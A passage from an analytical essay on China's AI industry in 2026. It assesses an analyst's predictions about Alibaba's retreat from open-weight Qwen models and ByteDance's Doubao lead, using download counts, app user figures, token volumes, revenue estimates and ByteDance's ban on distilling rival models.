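The Max models had always been closed, so the clearest change in the spring was in the Plus line. Alibaba published Qwen3.5-Plus in February but withheld its successor within months. It also started charging for Qwen Code, its coding tool. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*, another DeepLearning.AI article, connected these moves to the change in leadership and a wish for revenue, while noting that smaller Qwen3.6 models were still free to download. Events up to this point seemed to support Peng's view.

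Alibaba then published Qwen3.8-Max. The downloadable version lacks image input and can't take in as much text as the paid one. Companies that earn more than $50 million a year from selling access to the model, or from coding assistants built on it, need a separate licence. Qwen3.8-Max was still the strongest model Alibaba had given away. It scored 58 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, second among open-weight models to Kimi K3, which scored 60.

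Alibaba's figures for that month also showed more than 460 published Qwen models, up from nearly 400 in January, and over 300,000 versions modified by developers, up from 180,000. In *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, Rai (2026) reported that the 3 billion downloads came within six months. That is more than four times the total Peng gave for all Qwen downloads up to January, so the two figures may not count the same things. Qwen's lead is clear either way, since Hugging Face counted 418 million downloads for Google's models in 2026 and 227 million for Meta's.

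Alibaba doesn't publish what it spends on open models, so none of this measures investment. The evidence contradicts Peng if he meant the number of models and their reach, but he has been right for most of the time since March if he meant Alibaba's willingness to give away its best work.

The launch of Qwen4-Max on 16 November strengthened that second reading. Alibaba released the model only as a paid service. The launch post did not mention releasing its weights, though it promised to open smaller Qwen4 models, according to PyTorchKR's *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (2026), a summary on a Korean developers' forum. Qwen4-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters, as many as Qwen3.8-Max, but uses 71 billion for each token instead of 95 billion.

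Qwen4-Max came first on only 4 of the 16 benchmarks Alibaba published, although the company told the press that the model beat leading American and Chinese rivals at coding. It narrowly beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on one coding test, but on another, Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5 against 67.2 for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1, according to Stan (2026) in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*.

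Peng's idea that competitors would limit Alibaba's retreat from open models was sound, but he picked the wrong competitor. DeepSeek published V4's weights on 24 April, the day it launched the model, yet Alibaba was keeping its flagship closed that month, according to Own Your Mind's *Three Bets on Open Weights*. Alibaba changed course only after Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July. K3 had attracted more attention than any Chinese release since DeepSeek's R1, according to Nusca (2026) in *Is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max China's next top AI model?*, and Alibaba presented Qwen3.8-Max as the model that beat it. The timing suggests that Moonshot's success prompted the release, though Alibaba hasn't confirmed this. Such pressure has limits, since Alibaba still kept Qwen4-Max closed twelve days after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November.

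While Alibaba was withholding its best models in the spring, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai kept publishing theirs. *Open Language Models*, an October lecture by Lambert (2026), includes a timeline of key open-weight models. Its entries for 2026 all came from Z.ai and Moonshot, and its last Qwen release dated from April 2025. The selection is a matter of judgment and omits Qwen3.8-Max, but it shows how far download counts and technical leadership have diverged.

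Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on 3 December, according to *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026), which compared models on an index designed to stay consistent over time. It matched a score that a closed American model had reached 93 days earlier, almost exactly the three-month lag Peng had claimed in February. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

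## ByteDance's Doubao: the most-used chatbot

Doubao, which Alibaba has been trying to catch with its Qwen app, had a poor start. Peng described ByteDance's AI work in "TikTok's Parent ByteDance Quietly Builds Its AI Empire" (3 June 2025), an essay that AI Proem drew on for its profile of the company. ByteDance had run an AI lab since the mid-2010s, mostly to research language processing, but gave large language models little priority until ChatGPT appeared. Peng wrote that it had released its first large language model, Skylark, by mid-2023 and later renamed it Doubao. The Doubao chatbot followed in August and had only 1.3 million daily users by November.

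AI Proem compares that figure with ChatGPT's 300 million weekly users, without naming the year. Doubao's figure is almost certainly from 2023, because Doubao already had 26 million monthly users by May 2024, according to an AI-generated summary of a report by Caixin (2024). ChatGPT didn't reach 300 million weekly users until late 2024. The comparison therefore exaggerates Doubao's weakness, because it uses figures from different years and compares daily users with weekly users.

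ByteDance's chief executive, Liang Rubo, was unhappy with the slow start too. In early 2024 he complained that employees were "not sensitive enough to external changes", as Fortune (2024) reported. They did not start talking about ChatGPT until 2023, months after its release.

In his essay's subtitle, Peng called AI a battle that ByteDance could not afford to lose. The South China Morning Post's *AI takes priority at TikTok owner ByteDance* reported that a source close to the company had used nearly the same words in 2024 to describe the view of its founder, Zhang Yiming, and other influential figures. The source described the mood as "all in".

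The recovery was quick. By April 2024 Doubao had over 4 million monthly users on Apple devices, more than Baidu's Ernie Bot, according to the research firm Sensor Tower in Fortune (2024). In May ByteDance launched a family of nine Doubao models and charged as little as 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. It also built them into more than 50 of its own apps, including Douyin.

### Four hundred million users

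In December 2025, Peng told Fortune that ByteDance was probably the only Chinese company succeeding with AI among both consumers and businesses. The consumer part of this claim is easy to check because the research firm QuestMobile regularly estimates how many people use each app in China.

DeepSeek was well ahead in early 2025, according to QuestMobile figures given by AI Proem. By August, Doubao was first and DeepSeek was losing users, Chow reported in *ByteDance chatbot Doubao still China’s most popular AI app*. Doubao's lead then grew very large, according to the 2026 figures in TechNode's *QuestMobile* (2026) and those in 杨's *QuestMobile发布Q3中国AI应用市场发展报告* (2026), published in October.

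| Monthly active users, by QuestMobile's count | Doubao | DeepSeek | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter of 2025 | 110 million | 190 million | – |
| August 2025 | 157 million | – | – |
| First half of 2026 | 382 million | 130 million | 167 million |
| September 2026 | 419 million | 123 million | 158 million |

These counts cover only stand-alone AI apps. AI features inside other apps, such as WeChat and Alipay, reached 639 million people a month, with some overlap. A ranking of chatbot apps therefore understates the reach of Tencent, which can offer AI through WeChat to people who never open Yuanbao.

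Peng was right when he wrote in Recode China AI in March 2026 that Alibaba's Qwen app had closed some of the gap with Doubao, but that the 3 billion yuan Alibaba spent on promotion at Chinese New Year hadn't been enough to match it. The Qwen app had 30 million monthly users 23 days after its launch, according to KrASIA's *Doubao hits 100 million DAUs as ByteDance extends its AI lead*, while Doubao had 227 million in December 2025. By the first half of 2026, Qwen had grown from roughly an eighth of Doubao's size to more than two fifths. But Doubao won the holiday contest, passing 100 million daily users, according to a private survey cited in Reuters' *ByteDance's Doubao Won China's Holiday AI Chatbot Battle with 100 Million DAU* (2026).

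Qwen's monthly users fell by only about 5 percent between the first half of the year and September, so most of its new users stayed, but they don't use it much. 金融界's *豆包、DeepSeek分居月人均使用频次和时长首位，QuestMobile报告称AI入口大战接近尾声* (2026) reported from QuestMobile's data that Doubao's users opened the app 72 times each in September on average, against 65.9 for DeepSeek and fewer than 20 for Qwen. If the two sets of figures cover the same people, Doubao had under three times as many users as Qwen but more than nine times as many visits.

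ByteDance's promotion appears to have been cheaper. A company insider told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that Doubao had needed less marketing than any other ByteDance product to reach 100 million daily users. This was possible because ByteDance already owned Douyin. In the spring of 2025 it added Doubao to Douyin users' message contacts, a placement that would have cost an outside company a great deal. This saved ByteDance money, but it makes Doubao's growth weaker evidence that people preferred the product itself.

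### Selling models to businesses

Peng's judgment about the business is harder to test. Volcano Engine came late to China's cloud market and has relied on selling access to AI models to catch up, according to KrASIA. Liang told staff in January 2026 that selling this access had been Volcano Engine's fastest-growing business over the past year. In March Peng wrote that ByteDance was "eating into" Alibaba's AI cloud business, but he gave no figure.

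ByteDance's models processed 120 billion tokens a day in May 2024 and, according to Gordon, 12.7 trillion a day in March 2025. The Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing's AI Sector Attracts Over 95 Billion Yuan in Financing* (2026) put the daily average for the first half of 2026 above 180 trillion, about 1,500 times the level two years earlier.

But tokens are a poor measure of business success. The totals don't separate paying companies from people chatting with Doubao for free, and the tokens are cheap. If customers had paid the launch price of 0.8 yuan per million for all 120 billion daily tokens in May 2024, ByteDance would have earned about 96,000 yuan a day, or roughly $13,000. In late 2025, Gordon reported, ByteDance still charged about 37 cents per million tokens for its basic model, compared with 42 cents for DeepSeek.

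Revenue is better evidence, though ByteDance, a private company, publishes little. By July 2026 its AI revenue was about $4 billion a year, the most any Chinese company had publicly claimed, according to South China Morning Post figures cited in The Next Web's *ByteDance quietly makes $4bn a year from AI* (2026). Free chatbots bring in little, so much of that money probably comes from businesses.

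These figures support Peng's claim that ByteDance was succeeding with businesses, but they don't show that it had overtaken Alibaba, because none of them gives Volcano Engine's or Alibaba's share of the AI cloud market. Even market share would depend heavily on how it was measured. ByteDance sells tokens so cheaply that it will look much bigger in a ranking by tokens than in one by revenue.

The word "only" is now the most outdated part of the claim. In December 2025, Alibaba had many business customers, but its Qwen app had barely started. Less than a year later, the app was China's second most popular.

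Tencent is now also a serious competitor in office software. ByteDance launched Doubao Work, an agent for office tasks, on 25 August 2026. Within three months it had more than 8 million daily users and annualised revenue from business customers of over 2 billion yuan, a little under $300 million, according to company figures reported in 李's *豆包工作上线三个月DAU破800万，企业ARR突破20亿元* (2026). Tencent's rival product, WorkBuddy, had over 10 million daily users and annualised revenue above $500 million, according to Yicai Global's *Tencent, ByteDance Tout AI Office App Gains as User Numbers Surge* (2026). The revenue figures aren't fully comparable, because Tencent projected a full year from one week of sales.

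### Do more users make a better model?

ByteDance built its fortune on Douyin, an app that improves with use. Whenever someone watches a video to the end or skips it, the recommendation system learns more about what to show next. More users produce more of these signals, which make the app better and attract still more users. If chatbots worked the same way, Doubao's lead in users would eventually give ByteDance better models than its rivals.

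In January 2025 Peng presented the opposite view in an issue on MiniMax's chief executive, Yan Junjie, who thought it was a bad idea to apply the logic of the mobile internet to AI development. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, also reports that Yan rejected the formula "more users equals better products". One good reason to agree with him is that a recommendation system learns what it got wrong when someone skips a video, but a user who asks a chatbot for help with a hard proof usually can't supply the correct answer. A company can learn what people want from the model by studying millions of such conversations, but they don't contain examples the model could learn from.

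ByteDance's own record mostly supports Yan. In 2024 one of its Doubao text models ranked second only to GPT-4 among closed models in FlagEval, an outside evaluation, according to AI Proem. Since then Doubao's audience has grown enormously, while the best Chinese text models have usually come from other companies. The reverse happened at DeepSeek, which lost about a third of its monthly users between early 2025 and September 2026 but still makes models that other companies want.

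Grace Shao, an analyst of Chinese AI, told Gordon that ByteDance was stronger in images and video than in ordinary text models. In 2025 ByteDance's video model Seedance overtook Google's Veo on the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. AI Proem suggests that ByteDance benefits from its huge stock of video and from detailed information about how people filmed it. If that is right, ByteDance's models gained from the material people uploaded to its older apps, not from the number of people who chat with Doubao.

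Liang's assessment is close to Shao's. In January 2026 he told staff that ByteDance's foundation models were in the top tier in China and its image and video models in the leading tier internationally (Sun, 2026, *ByteDance CEO Says the Company's Primary Focus is Doubao/Dola AI*). He said the Doubao app still trailed the world's best competitors. Executives have reason to flatter their products, so his more modest ranking of the text models carries some weight. Two weeks later ByteDance made a bolder claim in public, saying that the professional version of Doubao 2.0 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro on complex reasoning at about a tenth of the cost (The Jakarta Post, 2026).

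### Money, people and a ban on copying

ByteDance can answer that it has only recently begun to spend on this scale. Its AI budget for 2026 was nearly 160 billion yuan ($23 billion), according to an AI-generated summary published with Caixin's *In Depth* (2026). More than half was for chips, and 20 billion yuan was for improving language models and their applications. The computing power also helped with recruitment. Zhou Chang, who had led the technical work on Qwen, left Alibaba for ByteDance in 2024, complaining of a shortage of computing resources. Wu Yonghui, who had spent 17 years at Google, took over Seed's basic research in February 2025. ByteDance also raised its bonus pool by 35 percent for the 2025 performance reviews.

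Despite the money, Seed had nothing comparable to Kimi K3, the text model that Moonshot released in July 2026. Moonshot was a much smaller company with fewer chips, but K3 was near the level of the best American models. Some Seed researchers wanted to catch up through distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Pekingnology's *ByteDance’s Ban on Distilling Rival AI Models unrelated to U.S. regulatory concern* summarised an account of the dispute by the Chinese journalist Luo Yihang, who relied on anonymous insiders.

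By Luo's account, ByteDance banned text generated by OpenAI's models from its training data in 2023. Seed's researchers argued for an exception after DeepSeek released R1, and again around the end of 2025, when American labs were installing Nvidia chips that Chinese companies couldn't buy. ByteDance turned them down both times. After Kimi K3, they proposed a compromise in which Seed would learn only from open-weight models it could run on its own servers, but Zhang himself rejected it. He has told the team several times, "We can accept being temporarily behind, but do not distill."

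Sources disagree about his reasons. Luo's sources said he wanted Seed to learn to make leading models by itself and that TikTok's troubles in the United States had almost no influence. The Information's sources thought the ban was partly meant to keep American regulators away. The ban dates from 2023, before the current quarrel over distillation, but TikTok was already under American pressure then, so the date doesn't show which account is right.

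The ban also complicates Yan's argument, since Seed may trail partly because it refused a shortcut that some competitors allegedly took. Anthropic has accused Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai of extracting outputs from its Claude models for training, but has not accused ByteDance. The accusations remain contested. If they are true, Seed's independent work may be better than its ranking suggests, though customers choosing a model today have little reason to care how it was trained.

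In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that ByteDance was training a model with as many as 10 trillion parameters, more than three times the 2.8 trillion of Kimi K3. Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *From TikTok to Frontier AI*, which relayed the report, noted that the model was still in pre-training and that ByteDance had not settled its final size. Seed has about 2,000 staff to work on it. A bigger model can learn more, but Seed fell behind even though it had more people and computing power than Moonshot, so size alone is a weak reason to expect it to lead.

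Doubao remains far ahead as an app. It passed 200 million daily users by September 2026, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly cuts Doubao’s general-session team after app passes 200 million DAU* (2026). Between June and September, however, the average time each user spent in Doubao fell 7.8 percent to 132.5 minutes a month, while DeepSeek's average rose 9.5 percent to 136.7 minutes, narrowly overtaking Doubao's.

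ByteDance has also become more willing to offer other companies' models. In 2025, when Tencent and Baidu added DeepSeek to their products, Doubao still used only ByteDance's own models. On 12 November 2026, ByteDance added Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to Doubao Work, alongside its own Doubao 2.1 Lite and Pro. ByteDance would have had less reason to offer competitors' models if its own were clearly the best for office work, though some business customers may just like having a choice.
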